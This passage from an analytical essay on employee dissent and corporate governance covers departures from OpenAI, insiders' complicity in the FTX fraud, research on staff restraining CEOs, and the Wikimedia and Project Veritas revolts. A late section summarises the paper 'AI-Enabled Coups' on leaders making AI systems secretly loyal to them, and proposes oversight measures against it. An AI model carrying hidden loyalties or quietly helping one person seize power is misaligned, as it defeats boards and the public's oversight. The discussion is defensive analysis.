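Most of this evidence is individual testimony, and people who publish resignation letters are unlikely to be typical employees. Those who stay and say nothing may accept the mission argument, need the money, enjoy the work or expect to be ignored. The 1,300 signatures show that concern is fairly widespread, but not how many signatories would act against their own company. Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

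Broader evidence is less directly relevant. The Atlantic article that quoted Sutskever drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, but it was journalism about how the company had changed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. That survey covered the whole field, and people's estimates of the danger don't show whether they would criticise an employer. Researchers could get better evidence by asking lab staff anonymously whether they had withheld a safety concern, and whether fear of helping a rival was one of the reasons.

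Resignations may also leave behind a workforce less inclined to object, as at companies where doubters took a buyout. OpenAI has lost many safety-minded employees since 2023. Miles Brundage left in 2024 after more than six years, and the company disbanded the team he advised, which studied how ready the world was for human-level AI (The Obsolete Newsletter). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks (Fortune, 2024). The pseudonymous commentator gwern claims, without giving figures, that careerists have replaced most of the people who once gave OpenAI its character.

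The process is evidently incomplete, because Robinson and the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter were still there to object in 2026. But if many of the people Bengio is addressing took his advice, the labs would lose the employees most likely to warn a board.

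## Why insiders at FTX and Alameda went along with fraud

About half the staff of Alameda Research, a small cryptocurrency trading firm, left in April 2018 over the conduct of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Over the next four years, colleagues who had stayed helped him take billions of dollars from customers of FTX, the exchange he founded in 2019. Three of them testified against him at his 2023 trial, so outsiders know an unusual amount about why they went along with it.

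### How the fraud worked

Customers deposited money with FTX to buy and sell cryptocurrencies. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers have someone to trade with. Bankman-Fried controlled both companies. He promised that FTX kept customers' deposits safe, but he let Alameda use them to repay its debts and pay for investments, political donations and property.

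Alameda got FTX customers' money in two ways. Some customers who thought they were sending money to FTX were sending it to Alameda's bank account. Alameda could also withdraw far more from FTX than it had deposited. If a customer sent $1,000, their FTX account still showed $1,000 after Alameda had spent it, and nobody would notice unless many customers withdrew at once.

They did so in November 2022. According to Judge Parker's ruling on Bankman-Fried's appeal, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021 but by only about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders then recalled some of their loans. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, said customers lost about $8 billion,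 investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

### Who knew, and when

The three main witnesses at the trial were Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer; Nishad Singh, its head of engineering; and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda after Bankman-Fried stepped down as its chief executive in 2021. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, and Christian Drappi, a software engineer at Alameda, also testified. The table is based on their testimony.

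| When | Who | What they did or learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Wang and Singh | Changed FTX's code so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero |
| Around the end of 2019 | Wang | Found that Alameda had withdrawn more than FTX had earned |
| Autumn 2021 | Ellison | Calculated that Alameda might need customers' money to repay its lenders |
| June 2022 | Ellison | Repaid lenders with customers' money and sent one of them a false balance sheet |
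| September 2022 | Singh | Learned that Alameda had borrowed about $13 billion from FTX |
| November 2022 | Sun, Drappi and most other staff | Learned that Alameda had spent customers' money |

### Small changes to the code

Wang had known Bankman-Fried for years and had been his roommate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Bankman-Fried asked him and Singh to let Alameda's balance go below zero, the request wasn't obviously criminal. FTX gave Alameda credit in return for its work as a market maker, and a market maker may need to borrow briefly to complete trades. But on the day of the change, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

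Wang testified that Alameda was supposed to borrow no more than FTX had earned in revenue. He later found that Alameda had taken about $200 million when FTX had earned about $150 million. When he asked why, Bankman-Fried told him to count Alameda's holdings of FTT, a token FTX had created. Wang accepted the answer because he trusted Bankman-Fried's judgment.

Alameda's credit limit then rose from a few million dollars to $1 billion, and finally to $65 billion. Market making could not explain the final limit, which was more than four times what all of FTX's customers together traded in a day in 2022. Wang told the jury he understood that using the deposits this way was "wrong", since customers had not agreed to it. But an engineer who refused to make the last change would have had to explain why he had made the earlier ones.

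The requests to Singh grew in a similar way. After helping to change the code, he backdated transactions to push FTX's reported revenue for 2021 above $1 billion. He also signed blank cheques, which helped hide that political donations came from customers' money. He often complained to Bankman-Fried about the large sums FTX was spending on property, celebrities and stadiums, yet he could keep quiet about a more serious subject, like the employees in research on voice and silence.

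In autumn 2021, Bankman-Fried wanted to put another $3 billion into start-ups. Ellison calculated that if markets fell, Alameda would probably be unable to repay its lenders without using FTX customers' money. He made the investments anyway. When lenders recalled their loans in June 2022, she testified, he directed her to repay them with customers' money. She also prepared seven alternative versions of Alameda's balance sheet and sent a lender the one he chose. Her false balance sheet is an extreme example of an unethical act meant to benefit an organisation.

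### Friends and housemates

After FTX moved to the Bahamas in 2021, Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Ellison lived for a time in the same penthouse with several colleagues. Singh had been a high school friend of Bankman-Fried's younger brother. Ellison had met Bankman-Fried when both worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and she dated him on and off from 2020 until spring 2022. Anyone in the group who challenged him at work would have faced him again at home, and the group had few friends nearby who didn't depend on him.

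All three also deferred to Bankman-Fried, who would have judged any objection they raised to his own conduct. Wang said that when he and Bankman-Fried disagreed, Bankman-Fried made the final decision. Singh testified that he had admired Bankman-Fried but had also found him intimidating. Bankman-Fried owned about 90% of Alameda, and Ellison continued to take important decisions to him after she became its chief executive.

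### The expected-value argument

Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of Alameda's early employees came from it. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian. She said he thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no force of their own, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good overall.

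Bankman-Fried reasoned in terms of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Ellison recalled him saying he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good.

Someone who always follows this rule of maximising expected value will eventually lose everything. Suppose a trader repeatedly bets all his money, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. Each bet has an expected value of 1.02 times the stake, so under the rule he should take it every time. After ten bets the average gain is about 22%, but he has only a 1 in 840 chance (0.51 to the power of ten) of having any money left.

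Even if the gamble had been good, the money belonged to customers who had not agreed to risk it. Many utilitarians also hold that people should follow ordinary rules against lying, because those who think they have found an exception are usually wrong, especially when they profit from it.

Ellison said working for Bankman-Fried had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". That is good evidence that the argument affected her, but its effect on the others is much less clear. Wang said he complied mainly because he trusted Bankman-Fried.

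### Afraid to stop

By summer 2022 the insiders could not simply stop, because Alameda no longer had enough cash to return the customer money it had taken. If they told customers, people would withdraw their money and FTX would fail. When Singh learned in September how much Alameda had borrowed, he confronted Bankman-Fried. Singh wanted to resign because he knew he was becoming party to "something heinously criminal", but he worried that his departure would bring the company down.

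Waiting to tell customers is seldom the kinder choice in such a position, though it can seem so. In an invented example, customers would lose $8 billion if they were told now. If insiders waited, customers would lose nothing if Alameda recovered and $12 billion if it didn't. Waiting would then reduce customers' expected loss only if the chance of recovery were above one in three.

The insiders had reason to wait even when recovery was unlikely, because a recovery might let them escape prosecution, while confessing would very probably lead to it. Every month of silence also added to what they would have to confess. Ellison testified that she had lived in dread of the truth coming out and felt relieved when it did.

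### Nobody to tell

FTX's executives had no directors with the power to dismiss Bankman-Fried, whereas OpenAI's executives could take their complaints about Sam Altman to a board that could dismiss him. John Ray, who replaced Bankman-Fried and had earlier overseen the liquidation of Enron, told the bankruptcy court in November 2022 that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. He said that a very small number of inexperienced people controlled the business, and that he had never seen such a complete failure of controls.

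The company had lawyers and compliance staff, but they didn't know enough to object. For example, lawyers drew up loans from Alameda to Bankman-Fried, who conceded that he had not told them the money came from FTX's customers. When FTX was collapsing, he asked Sun "to come up with legal justifications" for the missing money. Sun told him the facts didn't support any of the theories Sun could think of, and testified that Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all". Sun resigned soon afterwards.

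FTX also had no chief risk officer or risk management team. Bankman-Fried told the jury that this was by far his biggest mistake. Whether or not it was a mistake, it suited him, because a competent risk officer would have asked about a $65 billion credit limit.

### Staff who objected or left

Tara Mac Aulay, who helped found Alameda, wrote in November 2022 that she and a group of others had quit in 2018, partly because of "concerns over risk management and business ethics". Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, *Going Infinite* (2023), adds that the whole management team left, along with about half of the roughly 30 employees. They had first tried to get Bankman-Fried to leave, but he owned the company and refused. Time magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about him.

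One of their complaints was that Alameda couldn't find about $4 million worth of a cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried insisted that it would probably turn up, and according to Lewis it did, at an exchange in South Korea. People who had stayed could therefore conclude that he had been right and the critics too anxious. Alameda kept trading after the critics left, and Bankman-Fried now had fewer people around him who were inclined to doubt him.

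The evidence about LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX bought in 2021, is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that employees there had found the code giving Alameda special treatment in spring 2022, months before the collapse. LedgerX's chief risk officer reportedly told her manager, who raised it with Singh. The code stayed in place, and she lost her job that August. The report relies on the newspaper's sources and does not establish that the company dismissed her because of her warning. If the account is accurate, she used the proper channel, but her manager took the problem to one of the people who had written the code.

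Ray's team described other cases in a 2023 report. FTX dismissed a recently hired lawyer who had expressed concern about Alameda's lack of controls. After the president of FTX's American exchange complained about how Bankman-Fried and Singh ran the company, his bonus fell sharply and a company lawyer told him to apologise. He resigned instead. The cases fit a pattern in which FTX punished people for raising problems, although Ray's team had an interest in making the old management look bad because it was trying to recover money from former insiders.

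Ellison told Alameda's staff the truth at a meeting on November 9, 2022, which one employee secretly recorded. Drappi testified that Ellison said Alameda had repaid its loans with FTX customers' deposits and that Bankman-Fried knew. When someone asked who had made the decision, she said Bankman-Fried had. Her statements helped convict him, but she made them only two days before the bankruptcy, too late to protect customers.

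### Bankman-Fried's defence

Bankman-Fried testified that he hadn't defrauded anyone and had made "a number of small mistakes and a number of larger mistakes". He said he had believed Alameda could repay FTX because, even after counting that debt, its assets exceeded its liabilities by about $10 billion. He also said he had been surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. Singh contradicted this in his testimony, describing Bankman-Fried as "unsurprised" a month earlier by the larger figure of $13 billion.

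The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, and in March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Neumeister reports that Kaplan found Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury. On June 12, 2026, Parker and two other appeal judges unanimously upheld the conviction. They held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money under false pretences, however strongly he believed he would return it. Some of the investments paid off, though this did not make the transfers any less fraudulent. White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that the stake in Anthropic in particular helped to fund customers' repayment.

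He has since asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. He has also applied for a presidential pardon. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in June that the application was pending and that a White House spokesperson considered his chances slight. White notes that Bankman-Fried requested a pardon that applies only after a sentence is complete, so it would restore rights such as voting but not shorten his time in prison.

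### How far to trust the witnesses

Ellison, Wang and Singh had pleaded guilty and were hoping for lighter sentences. They had good reason to stress Bankman-Fried's influence, because doing so helped the prosecutors and made their own crimes look less deliberate. Kaplan later sentenced Ellison to two years in prison, and Singh and Wang to no further time in custody. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, pleaded guilty to different charges, did not testify for the prosecution, and was sentenced to seven and a half years.

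Prosecutors could support the witnesses' account of the fraud with the code, the false balance sheets and the recording of Ellison's meeting, which took place before anyone had been charged. Bankman-Fried has claimed that the government threatened witnesses, but when Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, he called that claim "wildly conspiratorial and entirely contradicted by the record" (quoted in Bitcoin Magazine). The witnesses' statements about their own motives are harder to check. Trust, admiration and fear leave little trace in code or accounts, and all three witnesses described these feelings after they had agreed to cooperate.

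### Loyalty, money, fear and ignorance

Most employees at FTX and Alameda did nothing about the fraud because they didn't know about it. Drappi worked at Alameda, which was spending the money, but learned of it only from Ellison's announcement. Loyalty may have made some of his colleagues less curious, but they would have needed access to the code or the accounts to discover much.

Money is a plausible motive for Wang, who testified that he owned about 10% of Alameda and 17% of FTX. Singh also had a large stake in FTX, and he borrowed millions of dollars from the company to buy a house after he learned of the $13 billion. Money is a weaker explanation for Ellison, who received millions of dollars in bonuses but had no shares in Alameda. She had asked for some, and Bankman-Fried told her it would be too complicated.

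The timing suggests that personal loyalty did more to draw Wang, Ellison and Singh into the fraud than to keep them there. Wang accepted the early withdrawals because he trusted a friend. But Ellison sent the false balance sheet in June 2022, after her relationship with Bankman-Fried had ended, and Singh stayed for two months after the balcony conversation, though by his own account he had lost much of his respect for Bankman-Fried. By then Ellison and Singh had both committed crimes themselves and expected the company to collapse if they spoke. None of the three is known to have gone to a regulator before customers began withdrawing their money.

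## When employees restrain a chief executive

Half of Alameda's staff left in 2018 without managing to remove its founder, but employees elsewhere have helped remove leaders and exposed some large frauds. Some economists think staff routinely restrain chief executives without public confrontation, because chief executives need their staff's effort.

### How a future successor limits a selfish boss

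*The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2010) presents a mathematical model of an entirely selfish chief executive who is about to retire. He can take home any of the company's money that he hasn't committed to investment. He first commits to an amount of investment, and the younger manager who will succeed him then decides how hard to work. She earns nothing extra this year, so she works hard only if he will leave her a company worth running.

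Some invented figures show what he does.

| What he leaves in the company | Cash the company produces this year | What he takes home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $60 million |
| $10 million | $90 million | $80 million |
| $30 million | $100 million | $70 million |

The chief executive doesn't care what happens after he retires, but he leaves $10 million because the manager's extra effort brings in another $30 million. He would leave more if he cared about the long run, so the manager only partly limits his selfishness.

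This restraint works best when the chief executive and the manager below him both contribute a lot. A chief executive who does nearly everything himself has little reason to please her. If she does nearly everything, what she learns now will be of little use in the top job, so she has less reason to learn it. She also needs a stake in this particular company, because a manager who could do equally well elsewhere would work hard whatever he did. She doesn't have to coordinate with anyone or complain, which the economists call "probably an easy way to get fired".

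Their data on large American companies support some of the assumptions. Other top executives were on average four years younger than the chief executive, and nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the company's top executives the year before. These figures don't test whether the younger executives restrained anyone.

Acharya and colleagues regard founders as a likely exception. A founder who sees the company as a labour of love already cares about its future, so he can safely keep the important tasks to himself. But if he turns out to care less than that, his subordinates will have little important work to withhold from him. And if he never plans to retire, none of them can expect to succeed him.

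### Executives who were there first

If subordinates do restrain chief executives, companies whose senior executives are more independent should make better decisions. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) tested this on large American companies between 1992 and 2002. It counted a top executive as independent if he or she had joined before the current chief executive took over, because chief executives usually influence later appointments.

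Companies with fewer independent executives were less profitable. After the economists adjusted for factors such as the chief executive's tenure, a drop of one standard deviation in independence was associated with a return on assets about 1.5 percentage points lower. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is about $150 million a year.

The difference also showed up in acquisitions worth more than $300 million. Four years after the deal, buyers whose executives were less independent had lost almost 30% of their shareholders' money, relative to what their past returns predicted, while the other buyers had lost about 15%. The two groups made about the same number of acquisitions, so independent executives seem to have improved the deals without preventing them. A second measure of returns showed no significant losses in either group, but still showed a gap between them over two years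 or more.

The causation could run the other way, since executives may leave a company they expect to do badly. Changes in independence tended to come before changes in profit, which is some evidence against this, but insiders can see trouble before it shows in the accounts. The researchers concede they have no "smoking gun". Their measure is also crude, because for 39% of the observations they knew the joining date of only one executive. The main results also appear in the published version by Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), and held after accounting for the board's independence.

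Landier and colleagues suggest that executives who doubt a chief executive's plan may delay it, quietly alter orders or even lie about whether the plan is feasible. A chief executive who expects this will avoid unpopular projects, including some good ones.

The finding is less reassuring for companies still run by their founders. Nobody there joined before the founder, except perhaps a co-founder, so the executives who seem to be the best check on a chief executive are mostly missing.

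### Who exposes large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements without an admission of guilt. Employees were the first to expose 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

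The researchers credited only whoever started the process of exposing a fraud. They credited the exposure of Enron, for example, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Employees who secretly tipped off a journalist would not count either, so the 17% figure may be too low.

Still, employees exposed only 17% of the frauds in the sample, although they are usually the first to know about a fraud. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so the study could not show whether loyal staff kept some of those hidden.

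Among employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and those in the sample who succeeded received $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection for whistleblowers introduced in 2002 had any effect. An employee with valuable equity in a start-up has a financial reason to stay silent, since exposing a fraud would probably reduce the equity's value.

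### Wikimedia in 2016

Lila Tretikov, executive director of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, resigned in February 2016 after a staff revolt. She had come from a software company in 2014. One cause of the revolt was the Knowledge Engine, a search project for which the foundation had obtained a $250,000 grant. Tretikov told staff that it was not a search engine, but the grant document was titled "Search Engine by Wikipedia", according to a timeline by Molly White, a Wikipedia editor.

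*WMF in limbo as decision on Tretikov nears* (The Signpost, 2016) recounts that Tretikov apologised at an all-staff meeting in November 2015 for making people feel devalued. The directors then told staff that they unanimously supported her. Later that month, 93% of employees answered an anonymous survey, and only 10% of respondents had confidence in the senior leadership. Respondents were nevertheless very proud to work there and trusted their immediate managers.

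The board then removed one of its own members, James Heilman, who had strongly opposed the grant. The Signpost (2016) understood that one complaint against him concerned his contact with unhappy staff. Heilman implied that he had lost his seat for wanting more transparency, which Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a fellow director, angrily denied.

Two senior managers resigned in February. Employees began criticising Tretikov on a public mailing list, and a principal engineer warned of an exodus from his department. Motherboard reported that many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors had also been in revolt for weeks. Tretikov announced her resignation on February 25, three and a half months after the staff meeting. Oliver Keyes, a researcher who had just resigned, complained that the board had not solved the problem "until it became a publicity issue as well as a staff complaint".

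Tretikov thought her critics didn't want the foundation to become a high-tech organisation. That may have been true of some, but the engineer Tim Starling replied that he agreed with her broad goals and doubted only her ability to achieve them. Staff and volunteers were relieved when Katherine Maher, the chief communications officer, took over temporarily, according to The Signpost's *interview with interim ED Katherine Maher* (2016). The board later made her appointment permanent.

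### Project Veritas in 2023

Unlike Tretikov, James O'Keefe had founded the organisation he led, Project Veritas, a right-wing nonprofit known for secretly filming journalists and others. In early 2023 its finance chief and its strategy chief raised concerns about his fundraising and his treatment of staff. O'Keefe allegedly tried to remove both, but the board reinstated them and put him on leave, according to Axios' *James O'Keefe ousted at Project Veritas* (2023).

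National Review reported that sixteen Project Veritas employees signed an 11-page letter to the board calling James O'Keefe a "power drunk tyrant". The organization had more than 65 employees (The Daily Wire's *James O’Keefe Resigns From Project Veritas*), so fewer than a quarter signed.

The directors had their own reasons to act. They accused O'Keefe of spending donors' money on personal luxuries (Fortune's *Project Veritas founder James O’Keefe removed*, 2023) and told staff that he had endangered the group's tax-exempt status (Anchorage Daily News' *Founder of right-wing sting organization fired after internal power struggle*, 2023). They also told major donors that employees in several departments had been ready to leave at once if his conduct went unaddressed, according to The Post Millennial's *Leaked email shows Project Veritas begging donors to stay*. Nine months later, OpenAI employees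 also threatened to leave, but their threat was directed at the board rather than the chief executive.

O'Keefe suspected the directors had stirred up the complaints. In a letter described in The Post Millennial's *Leaked letter details James O'Keefe's response following removal as CEO*, he said they had gone to employees to collect grievances. He included what he said was a text conversation in which a director and an employee discussed a raise if O'Keefe was gone. If the conversation is genuine, some of the complaints are less trustworthy.

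O'Keefe demanded that the directors resign, and left on February 20 when they refused. The board maintained that it had only suspended him, and said three days later that he could return (Stieber, 2023, *Project Veritas Says James O'Keefe Could Return*). He started a rival organisation instead. By September, Project Veritas had laid off much of its staff and suspended operations. The staff's complaints about him may have been justified, but the organisation seems to have depended on him as much as his admirers believed.

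### What helped staff to restrain a leader

Employees at Wikimedia and Project Veritas complained about conduct they had experienced, whereas most people who signed the OpenAI letter had not seen the evidence against Altman. Employees have little reason to object without direct knowledge of harm, and even those who have it may not object, as happened at FTX.

Employees also need careers that don't depend on the leader they would restrain. O'Keefe's two critics kept their jobs only because the board overruled him. Employees can be independent in this way and still have a stake in the company, and in Acharya's model managers care about the company's future because of that stake. The best-placed critic is probably someone who would lose if the company declined but doesn't owe the job to its chief executive. A founder's early recruits often have a stake in the company but depend on the founder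 for their careers.

Removing a chief executive is less frightening to employees when there is a credible alternative leader. Wikimedia had Maher, whom staff already knew. At OpenAI, the obvious candidate was Murati, but she declined to defend the decision that had given her the job. Project Veritas apparently had nobody who could replace O'Keefe.

Finally, someone with the power to dismiss the leader has to listen. Alameda's managers had nobody to appeal to in 2018, because Bankman-Fried owned the company. Project Veritas's directors acted within weeks, while Wikimedia's acted only after months of complaints and bad publicity. A reluctant board can be persuaded, but at Wikimedia this took so long that few senior people were left to take over.

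These conditions come from only a handful of cases. Neither Wikimedia nor Project Veritas had shareholders or staff equity, so employees risked less by objecting than they would at a technology company.

### What happens when AI does the work

A threat to resign loses force if the company can do without the employees who make it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could end that need by replacing them. They worry that a leader could make AI systems loyal to him, perhaps secretly, or keep the most capable systems for himself. The head of an AI lab would be unusually well placed to do either.

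AI labs are already some way along this path. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, 132 of its engineers and researchers said they used its AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to it. Models have improved a great deal since, so both figures are probably out of date.

Staff may keep their leverage for longer than such percentages suggest. Suppose AI does 90% of a lab's work, and 100 of its 1,000 employees do the rest, which AI can't yet do. Those 100 could still stop the company by walking out, as a small group nearly did at Market Basket. But the chief executive would have to keep only 100 people happy, and could choose them for loyalty. Once AI can do their work too, even a unanimous walkout would do the company little harm. In Acharya's model, this corresponds to the case where the chief executive no longer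 needs the manager's effort and so has no reason to leave her anything.

Automation would also weaken staff campaigns to protect a leader. If OpenAI's models had been able to carry on its research in November 2023, the directors could have let all 747 signatories go to Microsoft, provided the board controlled the models. But executives run a lab's computers from day to day, and a dismissed chief executive who kept control of them might hold out against the board, as Allen Wu did at Arm China by keeping the company's seal. Automation takes power from employees in either case, but that power may pass to the chief executive rather than to the directors.

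Fewer employees would also be able to notice wrongdoing. Bankman-Fried needed Gary Wang and Nishad Singh to change FTX's code, and both later testified against him. An AI system could make such a change without anyone but the chief executive knowing. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want labs to let outsiders check their systems for hidden loyalties, and to train those systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. A board could also insist on seeing records of what the chief executive asks the company's most capable models to do, provided that someone who doesn't report to the chief executive keeps those records.

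## Whether staff may rightly overrule a board

Wikimedia's staff helped drive out a chief executive whom the board supported, and OpenAI's staff brought back one whom the board had dismissed. In both cases, employees with no legal authority over the directors changed the outcome. Someone who approves of the first case but objects to the second needs a reason other than preferring the first result.

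In their letter, OpenAI's employees said they might resign, made that threat jointly, and demanded that the directors step down. Each of these acts needs a different justification.

### Resigning, threatening and demanding

Resigning needs the least justification. An employee may leave because she distrusts the board, wants more money or would rather work for Sam Altman, even if her judgment is mistaken. At most she owes her colleagues a decent handover, which matters more if she is the only person who knows how to shut down a dangerous system.

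A threat to do something permissible can still be wrong, as philosophers point out in discussing blackmail. A man may reveal his neighbour's affair, and he may ask the neighbour for money, but he may not demand money for keeping quiet. So although each of the 700 employees is free to resign, whether they may jointly threaten to do so depends partly on what they want. If they want an explanation or fair pay, they have a reasonable claim to it. If they want the company to release an untested model, the danger falls on other people, and the employees' freedom to resign does not justify the demand.

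Demanding the directors' resignation goes further, because it is a claim about who should govern the company. To justify it, staff would need good evidence that the directors were unfit, and one bad decision would not be enough. They would also need some assurance that the new directors would supervise the leader properly.

American labour law makes a similar distinction, but only to determine when an employer may punish a protest. A court citing *Nat'l Labor Relations Bd. v. Oakes Mach. Corp* (1990) described action by employees to influence who manages them as "normally unprotected". The main exception is when a change of manager affects working conditions. In *Bob Evans Farms Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (1998), restaurant staff walked out over a supervisor's dismissal. A federal appeals court accepted that their grievance was legitimate but refused to protect them because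 it considered a walkout an unreasonable way to protest. The same court questioned that test in *Trompler Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003), noting that under a 1962 Supreme Court ruling a protest doesn't lose protection merely for being unreasonable. The court still required the protest to be connected to the employees' own working conditions.

Market Basket's workers could connect their campaign fairly clearly to their own pay, since they feared for their bonuses and profit-sharing. WHAV's *Market Basket Workers Protected by Feds, but File No Charges* (2014) quotes a labour board spokesperson who called their campaign "protected, concerted activity". OpenAI's engineers could have made a similar argument about their jobs and equity. Its executives probably couldn't, because the law generally protects only non-supervisory employees, as the employment law firm Constangy pointed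 out after the crisis.

### The case for the staff

Staff who overrule a board can cite their freedom to leave, and can also argue that they know the company better than its directors do. OpenAI's researchers were in a good position to judge how much Altman's dismissal would harm the company, including whether it would survive. They were less able to judge whether he deserved to be dismissed, because the directors accused him of misleading the board and knew more than the researchers about what he had told it.

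Staff also have a stake in the company's survival, often a larger one than an outside director's. In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, Charan argues that companies are becoming more vulnerable as fewer highly trained experts produce more of their value. That is a good reason for directors to consult these experts but a weaker reason to let them decide, because investors and customers also have stakes, as does everyone else if AI is as dangerous as OpenAI's founders believed.

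A third argument is that people may rightly resist arbitrary power. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that many employees live under a kind of unaccountable government at work. A board that dismisses a leader without a hearing and refuses to explain itself seems to fit that description. But the unaccountable ruler in such arguments is usually the boss, whom OpenAI's staff wanted back.

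Ethan Marcotte, a web designer who has written a book in favour of tech unions, struggled with this question in WBUR's *OpenAI is a threat to labor* (2023). He applauded the OpenAI employees' letter as one of the most successful collective actions in the industry. But other tech workers had fought for safer conditions and a say in how companies use their labour, and he asked what OpenAI's workers had won by restoring "an influential CEO to his throne". They had not even requested a staff seat on the board. He answered that workers' power needn't be progressive to be worth defending. He was defending their right to act together rather than what they demanded.

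The AI researcher Andrew Ng defended the result more directly in *What's Next for OpenAI*. He granted that in most companies, it would be a sign of "awful governance" if a fired chief executive rallied employees against the board and got his job back. He made an exception for OpenAI because its directors had nearly destroyed so much value "for no apparent reason". His exception depends heavily on that last claim, but the directors did have reasons, sufficient or not, and many of them came out later in testimony. Someone who accepts Ng's argument should want staff to find out whether a board has a reason before they force it to back down.

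### The case against the staff

Directors have a fiduciary duty that most employees don't. A director who stood to lose $2 million if Altman left would have had to disclose that interest and would normally have abstained from the vote. Many employees had the same interest and could sign the letter without disclosing it. They had also seen little of the evidence, and because they signed publicly, nobody could tell how many had signed under pressure.

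*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also stop the company from working. In most companies, fear of layoffs and wage cuts makes employees more cautious than investors, but AI researchers have little to fear because other companies want to hire them. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, then gave shares to people whom the boards would find even harder to resist. It concedes that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. The employees' motives were probably more mixed than this theory suggests.

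Executives who sign such a letter are harder to defend than engineers who do, because officers owe fiduciary duties too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had been its top lawyer until that summer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Threatened Exodus Would Upend Legal Team Operation* reported that neither he nor Chang, his successor as legal chief, responded to questions about signing the letter. A company's lawyer represents the company and normally takes instructions from its board, so it is hard to see how one could properly join a public demand that every director resign.

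The law also limits how far people may help a competitor hire their colleagues. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), California's Supreme Court held that a publisher's president had breached his duty by secretly helping a rival recruit the company's staff. OpenAI's executives acted more openly, and most seem to have wanted to save the company rather than move it to Microsoft.

The most serious objection is that the staff's threat to leave could defeat oversight meant to protect outsiders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued soon after the crisis that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his team was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for the law journal Jotwell, adds that this will always be a problem when a company accepts strict limits but its talent and knowledge can move to one without them. If OpenAI's researchers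 had left, they would have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

### Does a charitable purpose matter?

At an ordinary company, a threat by staff to leave is useful evidence of what a dismissal would cost the owners. And if staff force the wrong chief executive on the owners, they can correct the mistake by electing directors who will try again to remove that person, as the sisters did at Market Basket.

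OpenAI's directors had to serve a charitable purpose. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the company's legal framework as requiring managers to put safety before profit, and OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Kwon was therefore wrong, as a general rule, to tell the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die", though he may have been right that the company's death in November 2023 would not have helped humanity.

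If staff wrongly overruled a charity's board, the public could not correct the mistake. The Harvard chapter explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's duties. If employees remove the directors, only the attorney general can still act for the public. This makes staff pressure harder to justify at a charity than at a business.

A charity's directors can still be wrong. They can use a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity to justify almost any decision, and they answer to very few people if they choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see some promise in such boards but warn that their independence makes it hard to hold them accountable for incompetence or a misguided view of the mission.

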